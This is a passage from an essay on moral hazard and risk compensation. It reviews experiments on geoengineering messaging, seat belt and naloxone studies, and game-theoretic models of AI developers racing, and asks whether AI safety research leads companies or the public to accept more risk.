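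Researchers who test a balanced description are therefore testing one of the messages least likely to make people relax. Their results are useful to a scientist deciding whether to discuss the subject in public, but they are a poor guide to how people react when someone with a product to sell describes the remedy.

### A third of a million Facebook users

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner paid for Facebook advertisements by a large American environmental group and compared the responses of about 340,000 users to different messages.

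In the first experiment, in 2018, about 172,000 users saw an advertisement asking them to "like" the group's page. Some versions asked whether clean technology could help with climate change, and others asked the same about solar geoengineering. Just under 2 percent of users clicked, and which version they saw usually made little difference.

The exception was an angry message about oil companies, illustrated with a picture of "madmen". One version described oil companies as still making excuses against climate action, while the other described solar geoengineering as their latest excuse. Among users interested in the environment, mentioning geoengineering lowered liberals' response by 0.74 percentage points and raised conservatives' by 0.61. Merk and Wagner think this difference came mostly from how the two sides reacted to the original attack on oil companies.

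In 2019 they ran two more experiments with users interested in the environment. They asked about 91,000 people to sign up for a newsletter in one, and about 82,000 people to like the page in the other. In one geoengineering message, they warned people not to let the technology distract them from cutting emissions. In another, they presented it as a way to limit climate change without cutting emissions, and asked for help exploring it.

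| Message | Liberals who signed up | Moderates who signed up | Liberals who "liked" | Moderates who "liked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 2.70% | 2.55% |
| Don't let geoengineering distract from cutting emissions | 0.89% | 0.86% | 3.07% | 3.56% |
| Help explore geoengineering | 1.25% | 0.90% | 2.74% | 2.40% |

In Merk and Wagner's experiment, newsletter sign-ups among liberals fell by more than half with one geoengineering message and by about 40 percent with the other. These results don't fit well with the "little effect" in the paper's title, and Merk and Wagner acknowledge that geoengineering crowded out engagement with climate action here.

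Still, it's not clear that these people had relaxed. Someone who declines to help explore geoengineering may care a great deal about emissions. The message with the largest fall was a request for help cutting emissions, but it was also longer and introduced an unfamiliar technology only to tell people to ignore it. When Merk and Wagner used nearly the same words to ask for likes, they did better among moderates than with the plain message. The newsletter experiment shows that mentioning a remedy can lose a campaign supporters, but it is weaker evidence that the remedy made anyone care less about the problem.

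### When carbon removal looked like a solution

A well-known study of a different remedy, taking carbon dioxide out of the air, had a contrary result. In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai, Kim Wolske and two colleagues surveyed 984 American adults, some of whom first read about carbon removal. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reported that reading about machines that capture carbon made climate change seem less threatening, and that this reduced support for climate policies. The pattern held across the political spectrum but was strongest among conservatives. But reading about planting forests didn't lower the sense of threat, and it raised conservatives' support for climate policy.

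The words "in turn" matter because the researchers measured an indirect effect. Suppose reading about carbon removal lowers a person's sense of threat by 0.2 points, and each point of threat raises support for climate policy by 0.5 points. The indirect effect is then a loss of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 points of support. But if the same text also raises support by 0.1 points in another way, such as by making the problem seem solvable, overall support stays the same. In some cases, the researchers did find direct effects that offset part of the loss. They identified a way in which people could relax, but this doesn't establish that readers ended up supporting climate policy less.

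The same four researchers later ran two more experiments. According to the Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022), any moral hazard was very small or absent, depending on the design. Sol Hart, one of the four, concluded that people who communicate with the public shouldn't be "overly concerned" about it. The researchers were willing to report a weaker result than their first one, which counts in their favour.

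### Games with real money

People answering a survey don't have to consider what others will do. In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) studied how people act when they do, using a game played by 120 students in groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, every student had 100 units of money and decided how much to spend on protecting the group from a disaster. Spending by one student helped all three, so each had a reason to let the others pay. The students' earnings depended on how they played and averaged about $21.

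In half of the sessions, if the students had spent too little on protection, they could use geoengineering from the sixth round onwards. It was free to use but couldn't fully replace protection. Students differed in how much geoengineering suited them, and too much of it was costly. The highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group.

In the first five rounds, students in both kinds of session spent about 48 units each. Spending then fell, as it usually does in games like this, to an average of 33 units without geoengineering and 41 with it. The remedy slowed the decline but didn't make students more generous than they had been at the start.

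Cherry and his colleagues suggest that the students were protecting themselves from one another. A student who feared that someone else would choose too much geoengineering could reduce the need for it by paying for more protection. The fear was reasonable, since groups used about 25 percent more geoengineering than was best for them.

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, varied how well geoengineering worked. People generally did more to cut emissions when geoengineering was available, but they did significantly less as it became more effective and its results more certain. Those who stood to gain most from it tended to do less, while those it could hurt did more.

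This result makes the surveys less reassuring. Most people in them were reading about a remedy that sounded dangerous and might not work. Alignment researchers hope to offer something much more attractive. An interpretability tool doesn't release acid into the atmosphere, and few people would pay to prevent its use. The public may therefore relax more about AI than about the climate, especially if the research goes well. If it does, some relaxing would be sensible, provided people didn't give up more protection than the remedy supplied.

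*Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline 2024) describes an online game that also tested the person offering the remedy. Four "citizens" had 100 cents each and would lose everything unless together they contributed 160 cents to prevent a disaster. A fifth player, the "policymaker", could use geoengineering at no cost. It had a 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of preventing the disaster completely, and no side effects if it failed. The policymaker knew the actual chance, while the citizens knew only the five possibilities and whether the policymaker had used geoengineering.

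Citizens contributed about the same amount either way. In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues didn't tell half of the citizens what the possible chances were. Those citizens could be as optimistic as they liked, but they still didn't contribute less.

The policymakers seem to have expected the citizens to relax. When geoengineering had a 90 percent chance of working, 99 percent of policymakers used it. When it had a 10 percent chance, only 39 percent did, although using it could do no harm unless the citizens relaxed. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), which first reported the game, concluded that the policymakers' expectation caused the damage and that moral hazard itself caused none.

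That conclusion is plausible, but some policymakers may have thought that a 10 percent chance wasn't worth bothering with. The policymakers were also ordinary people recruited online, with 60 cents at stake. For the citizens, relaxing would usually have been a mistake. If the policymaker always used geoengineering, it would work half the time on average, so citizens who contributed nothing could expect to keep 50 cents each. If they all contributed 40 cents, they were certain to keep 60 cents each. The game shows that people don't always relax when they shouldn't, but it can't show what they would do if the remedy were good enough to rely on.

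The game gives safety researchers a reason not to hold back a useful method just because the public might relax. It offers little guidance on whether to hold one back because it would speed up AI, since Andrews and colleagues deliberately gave their remedy no side effects.

### Drivers and drug users

The oldest argument of this kind is about cars. In the late 1960s, the United States began requiring seat belts, padded dashboards and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without this equipment. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the equipment had saved no lives overall. He used data from 1947 to 1965 to predict how many people would have died without the new rules, and found that about as many had died with them in force.

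Peltzman's explanation was that drivers had used the extra protection to drive more dangerously. To cancel the benefit completely, they would have needed about 20 percent more crashes severe enough to kill. He also found some evidence that deaths had fallen among people in cars and risen among pedestrians. We would expect this pattern if drivers were taking risks that fell partly on others, and it is the pattern that should worry people about AI companies.

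His conclusion depends heavily on the prediction. If his model didn't fully account for something else that made roads more dangerous after 1965, such as more young drivers or more drinking, safety equipment would look useless even if it was saving thousands of lives.

Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found a better test in 2003. American states had passed seat belt laws at different times, and the laws made many more people wear belts. This let Cohen and Einav compare changes in deaths between states that had just passed a law and states that hadn't. They found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall. If belts had also made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but they found no significant sign of this.

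The belts saved fewer lives than the government's road safety agency had assumed. Drivers may have become a little less careful, or the most dangerous drivers may have been the least likely to obey the law. Either way, drivers kept most of the protection.

A more recent dispute is about naloxone, a drug that can revive someone who has overdosed on opioids. Many American states passed laws making it easier to get. In a 2018 paper, the economists Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee compared states that passed these laws at different times. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts after the laws, and no overall reduction in opioid deaths. In the Midwest, opioid deaths rose by 14 percent. Doleac and Mukherjee suggested that naloxone had made drug use less frightening and had also kept alive people who continued using drugs.

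Critics objected that passing a law doesn't necessarily make naloxone available, and that fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, was reaching different regions at different times. If it reached the Midwest just as states there were passing their laws, the laws would appear to have caused deaths that were due to fentanyl. Emergency visits may also rise because more people survive long enough to reach a hospital. Daniel Rees and colleagues studied the same kind of law over a longer period and found that it reduced opioid deaths by roughly a tenth.

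The naloxone dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether people relax when a remedy is available, even with thousands of deaths to count and dozens of states to compare. It also shows that a risky activity can increase without people becoming more careless, because some of those kept alive by a remedy will go on taking the risk.

### From voters to lobbyists

Most of these studies concern ordinary people making decisions for themselves. Governments make most of the important decisions about climate change and AI, and lobbyists try to persuade them. An experiment in which someone reads one paragraph and answers questions a few minutes later can't show how years of lobbying would affect a government's decisions.

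At least one politician has used geoengineering in this way. In 2008, while Congress was arguing over a major climate bill, former House speaker Newt Gingrich published an article presenting geoengineering as a reason to ease off on emissions cuts, according to *Geoengineering*, an excerpt on Wagner's website. The bill never passed, but nobody can say that the article was the reason, since opponents of climate laws already had plenty of other arguments.

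Wagner doesn't think his null results settle the matter. He told Anthropocene Magazine for *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024) that public opinion matters "a lot less than what vested interests want". Another page on his website, *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, predicts that such interests will surely use geoengineering as one more reason to do too little about emissions. This would count as moral hazard in the broad sense, but these interests needn't have relaxed, because they would be using the remedy as an excuse for what they already wanted.

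Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo offer a partial answer. Even if officials are more easily tempted than the public, they have to consider what voters want, so voters who haven't relaxed may hold them back. This argument is stronger for issues that voters follow closely than for the details of a licensing bill.

SRM360 points out that it would also be hard to tell afterwards whether geoengineering had weakened climate policy, because nobody can observe the same world without it. People once had similar worries about preparing for climate change, for instance by building flood defences. No one knows whether the growing attention to such preparations has slowed emissions cuts.

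AI companies are better placed than oil companies to use a remedy as an excuse. SRM360 traced the funding of geoengineering research and found no money from fossil fuel interests, though it couldn't identify the source of almost 1 percent. An oil company that wants to cite geoengineering therefore has to rely on other people's work. In AI, the companies that a law would restrict do much of the safety research themselves, choose which results to publicise, and employ lobbyists.

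### Testing it on AI

In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, the harm it is already doing, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is evidence against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from those harms. The experiments don't show how people react when they read that someone is working on a solution.

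The geoengineering studies suggest how to find out. Experimenters could recruit people for a survey on several topics, so that they don't guess its purpose, and divide them into five groups:

| Group | What they read |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about AI |
| 2 | Why some researchers think advanced AI could be catastrophic |
| 3 | The same, plus a balanced account of alignment research and its unsolved problems |
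| 4 | The same as group 2, plus a company's enthusiastic description of its safety work |
| 5 | The same as group 2, plus a company's promise to pause if its models become too dangerous |

All participants would then estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and say whether they supported a licensing law or an international halt. They could also donate part of their payment to a group campaigning for regulation, which would be a stronger test of their support than a survey answer because it costs them money.

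Comparing groups 2 and 3 would show whether a remedy makes people who already know about the danger relax. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would show whether news about alignment research leaves people more or less worried than no news. The two comparisons could give opposite results, because an article on alignment might reassure readers who already know the risks and alarm everyone else. Its overall effect would then depend on how many people already knew about the danger. Group 4 is included because Raimi and colleagues found that optimistic descriptions did the most harm.

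If people in groups 3 to 5 thought a catastrophe less likely but supported regulation as much as before, the remedy would have changed their beliefs without weakening the pressure on companies. Critics would have a much stronger case if support for regulation fell too, especially in group 5, because a company can withdraw a promise after the bill has failed.

The experiment would have to be large. If about half of people support a licensing law, it would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points in support. Detecting a change of 2 points, which could still decide a close vote, would take about 9,800 per group.

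An experiment of that size would still be about the public. To learn about officials, researchers could work with a group that already sends briefings to legislators' offices. The group could choose at random which offices receive a page on companies' safety work with their briefing, then record which legislators later sponsored or weakened AI bills. Congress has only 535 members, so the researchers would probably need to include state legislatures, which together have more than 7,000 members and have passed most of America's AI laws.

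## Do developers take more risk when safety improves?

Developers, like voters and lawmakers, might relax when safety improves. A developer with better safeguards may release stronger models, or release them sooner, and so lose some of the safety it gained. Drivers kept most of the protection they got from seat belts, but AI companies may keep less of theirs because, unlike drivers, they are racing each other.

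### The break-even point

If each deployment of a new AI system carries an independent probability r of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n deployments is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 1 percent, ten deployments carry a total risk of 9.6 percent.

Suppose safety research cuts r to 0.6 percent. Ten deployments would then carry a total risk of 5.8 percent. But if companies deploy more often because the systems are safer, the total returns to its old level at about 17 deployments. At 20 it reaches 11.3 percent, which would put people in more danger than before the research, even though each system is safer.

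When the risks are small, the total risk is roughly the number of deployments times the risk of each. Research that cuts the risk of each deployment by 40 percent therefore raises the total only if deployments rise by more than about two-thirds, and research that halves the risk raises it only if they more than double. Evidence that a safeguard led to extra deployments is therefore not enough to show that it made people less safe.

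Companies could also stick to ten deployments but release stronger, more dangerous models. If that raised the risk per deployment from 0.6 to 0.9 percent, the total risk would be 8.6 percent, and about a quarter of the safety gain would remain. To lose the whole gain, companies would have to accept more risk per deployment than they did before the research. It isn't obvious why they would, but in some models of technology races they have a reason to.

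The formula can also overestimate the risk of extra deployments. If every system has the same hidden flaw, the tenth deployment may add little to the risk from the first nine.

### Trading precautions for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level c between 0 and μ, then chooses its level of precaution s, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

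Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If one of n teams cuts its precautions s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins, which it already had a 1/n chance of doing. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams take complete precautions if μ/(en) is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 percent for five.

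Armstrong and colleagues didn't include a safety breakthrough in their model, but it is easy to add one. Suppose researchers reduce how much precautions slow a team down, so that its score becomes c − ks, with k below 1. This has the same effect as raising μ to μ/k, which always lowers the risk in this model. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, halving the slowdown from precautions lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to zero.

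Suppose instead that researchers make skimping less dangerous, so that the chance of disaster becomes m(1 − s), with m below 1. Repeating the calculation for the same two teams gives a very different result:

| Reduction in the danger of skimping | Precautions the teams choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 60% |
| 33% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | 25% |

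Precautions now add less safety, so the teams drop them to gain speed. They drop so many that the total risk rises. Once they have no precautions left to drop, further research can only lower the risk.

The numbers depend on very simple assumptions, including that teams see losing to a rival as being as bad as a disaster. But they show that the kind of safety research matters. Research that makes careful development faster gives teams a reason to be careful, but they can become less careful if research makes careless development less dangerous.

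### When competition uses up the gain

The political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors have studied this problem in more detail, and *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova et al., 2022) is an interactive version of one of their models. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, written by the group that built the app with Trager, opens with a hypothetical puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet a few years later the systems on the market are just as risky as before.

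In the model, companies can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes any given level of performance safer, but it also lets companies push for more performance to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole safety gain.

Whether a safety advance lowers risk depends on how far companies are from a performance boundary, beyond which extra performance is too expensive to be worth buying. Companies at the boundary can't turn the advance into more performance, so it always lowers risk. Companies well short of the boundary are limiting performance partly for safety, so a small advance may only lead them to increase performance. A large advance still lowers risk, because they reach the boundary before using up the whole safety gain.

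Safety research is therefore most dependable when companies care little about safety, because they will already be at the boundary. But these companies are also the least likely to adopt a costly safety method unless the law requires it. A company that holds back a finished AI model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, is not at the boundary, so the theoretical model predicts that it would use part of any safety gain to release more.

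Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety advance can even raise the total risk in the model, but describes this as very unlikely in practice. The increase requires an advance that works at every level of performance and a particular formula for determining who wins.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a safety advance can more easily raise the overall risk. The paper models two countries that can use the most powerful version of a technology they know how to build, use a weaker version they understand better, or wait. In one example, losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster, both countries always use it. Between 17 and 20 percent, the country that is behind waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. A safety advance that lowers the risk from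 21 to 16 percent therefore leads both countries to stop waiting, which raises the overall chance of disaster. Lowering the risk further brings the overall chance back down.

More enmity between developers makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety advances more likely to help. Bitter rivals will use the riskiest version of the technology anyway, so making that version safer doesn't lead them to take more risk.

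### What the models of 2026 add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of a safety gain three competing companies would offset by taking more risk. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Moving faster improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys all three. In the baseline, the companies spend half their computing power on capability research, take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts, and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe during that time.

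Gan then makes safety research more productive:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies keep their old speed | Computing power they now choose to spend on capabilities | Risk at their new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The companies speed up each time safety research improves, because another month of delay then removes less danger, but this cancels only between a quarter and a third of the safety gain. Each company also counts only a third of the danger it adds and fears losing the prize, so it accepts a month's delay only if the delay adds 33 times as much safety as it would require if one rule slowed all three companies equally.

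Making safety research less productive doesn't slow the companies down either. When its productivity is three-quarters of the baseline, a month of delay adds so little safety that they race as fast as they can, and the risk reaches 89 percent.

Gan acknowledges that these figures are illustrative. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how much the prize would have to depend on speed for them to do so.

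*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance by racing. The firms face no risk while the more advanced one is at or below the threshold, but could lose everything if it goes above. They race when that danger is low and can pace themselves to stay at the threshold when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

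Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year if both firms race, and safety advances at half racing speed. Pacing gives them 10 percent growth and no risk. In the simplest version of the model, where the hazard above the threshold is constant, pacing is worth more to both firms than racing only if that hazard exceeds 10 percent a year. In general, the hazard must exceed (1 − g) × a, where g is the speed of safety as a share of racing speed and a is the growth in profits when both race.

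If the hazard is 12 percent a year, firms do better by pacing than by racing. Research that cuts the hazard to 8 percent makes racing the better choice, and ten years of racing at 8 percent carries a 55 percent chance of disaster. Research that raises the speed of safety progress from half to 70 percent of racing speed has the opposite effect, because firms then do better by pacing whenever the hazard exceeds 6 percent. Exceeding that threshold is only a minimum condition for pacing, since each firm may still be tempted to break away and take the lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race, even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

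Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that teams took more risk when they knew more about one another. But the teams in that earlier model choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up. Real companies can respond too, so the newer result is probably the better guide to whether they should let outsiders test their models.

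*Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing can't start again. This helps explain why safer technology might lead firms to accept more total risk. A firm keeps going as long as the next step raises its profits proportionally faster than it adds danger. The dangers the firm has already survived don't affect the decision.

In a simple case with two firms, each year of development raises a firm's profits by 10 percent, and the yearly hazard of disaster starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a year. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop after ten years, when the hazard reaches 10 percent. The total risk of disaster over those years is 39 percent. If safety research halves the rate at which the hazard rises, they continue for 20 years and the total risk is 63 percent. But if they run out of money or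 chips after ten years, the same research lowers the total risk to 22 percent.

Firms may go further still if they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, because each would rather stop second. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) adds that once a market passes a certain size, firms race even though they expect to lose from racing on average. But competition can also slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some may delay entering a market to learn from their rivals' experiments.

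### A number nobody knows

The break-even calculation depends on how much safer the research makes each deployment, which nobody knows. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Amodei's argument that today's models make this research more productive is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't provide that measurement.

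Gan shows why that matters to a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying development by more than a year. Without safety research, the most advanced model in the paper's example would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If each halving took 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power devoted to safety, the work would take at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, because development takes 18 at full speed and the regulator permits 12 more. If safety research were half as productive, the company couldn't keep to both limits.

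Companies face the same uncertainty. A company that overestimates a safeguard may think the extra risk it takes offsets a third of the safety gain when it actually outweighs the whole gain.

### A race between strangers

How developers respond to safety research also depends on how much attention they pay to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested this by having pairs of people recruited online act as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each participant chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

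Whoever had gone further won a £2 prize but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups.

Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covered 338 people and left out the first round. Participants chose unsafe development 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Domingos and Han had originally planned to compare only the 60 and 90 percent groups, which did not differ significantly.

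That comparison is a fair test of risk compensation. Someone who chooses unsafe development 56.4 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of a setback after winning if the maximum risk is 90 percent. If the maximum is 60 percent, they would have to choose it about 85 percent of the time to face the same chance. People didn't choose it more often, so they kept the whole benefit of the lower risk.

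The 10 percent group took more risks, but their typical chance of a setback was still only about 6 percent, compared with 33 percent in the 60 percent group. Even choosing unsafe development every time wouldn't have cancelled the benefit. The small difference in behaviour may not be due to the difference in setback risk, because Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later and recruited far more of its members from South Africa. Once they accounted for nationality and other differences between the groups, the difference in behaviour was no longer statistically significant.

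People barely responded when the technology became safer or when it became more dangerous. The weak response to added safety is reassuring, but the weak response to added danger is a reason to doubt that fear of a disaster will restrain a race.

Participants paid more attention to their opponents. After an opponent chose unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do the same in the next round were roughly 2.3 times as high. The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. After a round in which both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter in one version of the analysis, but the effect wasn't significant in another. When the participant had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent hadn't, a lead no longer lowered those odds. Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their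 planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk. A catastrophe caused by an AI company would hurt everyone else too, so the company has less reason to be careful than these participants did. But a company has lawyers, investors and months to think, and may respond to a change in risk that someone playing for £2 would ignore.

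### Releases that safeguards made possible

AI companies have sometimes said that a safeguard let them release a product more widely. When OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, it said that progress with safeguards had made this possible. It listed improvements such as a free content filter and models that followed instructions better.

OpenAI did much the same with DALL-E 2, its image generator, in 2022. At first it admitted users gradually and stopped them from editing photographs of real faces. In September it lifted that restriction after improving its filters, and later that month it opened DALL-E 2 to everyone, again crediting better safety systems. The face-editing change is particularly useful evidence because OpenAI had withheld one feature over a specific danger and restored it after working to reduce that danger.

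But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to end the waiting list for DALL-E 2. About five weeks earlier, Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator that anyone could download. A company under that pressure would rather tell the public about its filters than about its competitor. Without internal records, outsiders can't tell whether the filters led OpenAI to open access sooner or only gave it a reassuring way to explain the decision.

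In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with new filters meant to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy required such protection for any model that was dangerous enough. The company hadn't established that Opus 4 was, but it couldn't rule this out. Adding the filters allowed it to release the model without first settling the question.

Mythos is the strongest case, because Anthropic kept it off general sale until stronger safeguards were ready. If the company would have waited longer without those safeguards, they brought the release forward, though competition would probably have limited how long it waited.

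Whether such a release raises the total risk depends on what the company would have done without the safeguard. Suppose a company expands access to a hacking model from 50 trusted organisations to a million customers, with a filter that stops 99.9 percent of misuse attempts. Even if the new customers are no more likely to attempt an attack than the trusted organisations were, there are 20,000 times as many users, each a thousandth as dangerous, so the total risk is 20 times higher than before. But if the company would have released the model to the same million customers without a filter, the filter has cut the risk by a factor of a thousand.

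## Does preparing for a technology make it look inevitable?

Some philosophers think that preparing for a technology decades before it exists can make people feel they have to accept what was only a guess about the future. They developed this complaint in the 2000s, in a debate about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules.

### If and then

Alfred Nordmann (2007), a philosopher and historian of science, argued in *If and Then* that much of the ethics of nanotechnology rested on a trick. A writer starts with something that might become possible, such as a machine that reads minds, and then describes a consequence that seems to need attention now, such as a threat to the privacy of people's thoughts. The writer is now treating the machine as if it were on its way, though nobody has checked whether anyone could build it.

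Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. If doctors could make people immortal, refusing to do it might be as bad as killing them. That is reasonable, but it easily becomes the claim that anyone who questions ageing research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Nordmann contrasted this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the danger was real and then looked for ways to slow or stop it, rather than asking for an ethics of life under water.

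Nordmann also distrusted forecasts that extend a curve. In 2002 paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of one workshop suggested that patients might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that spelling out letters by concentrating wasn't an early stage of transmitting thoughts, so there was no trend to extend. In 2023 two research teams used implants to turn attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster being about half the speed of normal speech. The workshop's date was too early, but the possibility deserved more attention than Nordmann gave it.

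Another of Nordmann's examples of an "incredible" future crowding out the present has aged worse. Bostrom had written that nobody could rule out human-level AI by 2050, so people should consider the possibility that someone would build it. Anyone who used Nordmann's article to decide which technologies to ignore would have ignored AI. His logic is still sound, though, because being unable to rule something out is a poor reason to expect it.

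Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, added that philosophers who discuss the ethics of a technology "lend further credibility to its power and promise". They thought this was why nanotechnology's most visionary promoters had been the first to ask for ethical debate. They also feared the opposite effect, that worries about far-off applications would make useful current work look suspect.

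The usual reply is that waiting for certainty leaves no time to prepare. If a treaty takes ten years to negotiate and a technology becomes certain only three years before it arrives, diplomats who waited will finish seven years late. Nordmann and Rip answered that attention is limited. While ethicists worried about mind-reading, they mostly overlooked brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, which can also alter people's moods and even personalities. The philosopher Armin Grunwald takes a middle position, accepting speculation as long as people make clear how well founded it is and don't treat it as applied ethics.

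Preparing for a harmful technology can do more harm than good if it makes the technology more likely to arrive. Suppose the technology has a probability p of arriving, and preparation raises that probability by d but cuts the harm by a fraction f. Leaving aside the cost of preparing and any benefits of the technology, preparation lowers the expected harm if (p + d)(1 − f) < p, or equivalently if d < pf/(1 − f). If p is 20 percent and f is a quarter, preparing helps unless it raises the probability of arrival by more than about 7 percentage points. If p is 80 percent and f is still a quarter, preparing always helps, because the expected harm would be slightly lower than without preparation even if the technology were certain to arrive.

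People therefore have good reason to worry that preparing for AI makes it more likely if they think someone could still stop it, but little reason if they think it is almost certain to arrive.

### How a field might slide

Preparation could push a technology forward by changing what people expect. Nordmann's example is Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. It came true partly because chip companies planned around it. If AI forecasts work the same way, we would expect investors and officials to change their plans after hearing them, even when no new method has appeared.

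Research also creates a group of people with a stake in continuing it. A new institute hires staff, trains students and needs another grant. Its researchers may be honest about the risks and still find it hard to recommend closing their own field. It is a sign of this problem when researchers keep asking for money after their results count against the technology.

Having a method ready can make its use more likely even if it changes nobody's opinion. A government facing a deadly heatwave can't spray particles into the stratosphere if nobody has designed the aircraft. If readiness is what counts, we would expect governments with a working method to use it sooner than equally desperate governments without one.

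All of this can contribute to a slippery slope. In the logical version of the slippery-slope argument, anyone who permits one thing has no principled reason to forbid the next. In the causal version, permitting research now makes later use more likely, even if the people who approve the research would reject that use today.

Suppose research has a 50 percent chance of leading to outdoor tests, tests have a 40 percent chance of leading to a national programme, and a programme has a 30 percent chance of leading to use. The chance of use by this route is 6 percent. If it would have been 2 percent without the research, the research has made use more likely, and the slippery-slope argument holds. But if, without the research, a panicking government would have had an 8 percent chance of trying an untested method, the research has made use less likely.

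The causal argument would be wrong about a technology if bad results regularly ended the research, or if countries that blocked the research went on to use the technology as soon as countries that allowed it. Its supporters need to say how long it should take for research to lead to use, because otherwise they can always answer that not enough time has passed.

### Asilomar

Genetic engineering has a long enough history to test this. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. The biologist Robert Pollack rang him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

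By 1974 combining DNA from different species had become much easier. In a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but biologists seem to have complied.

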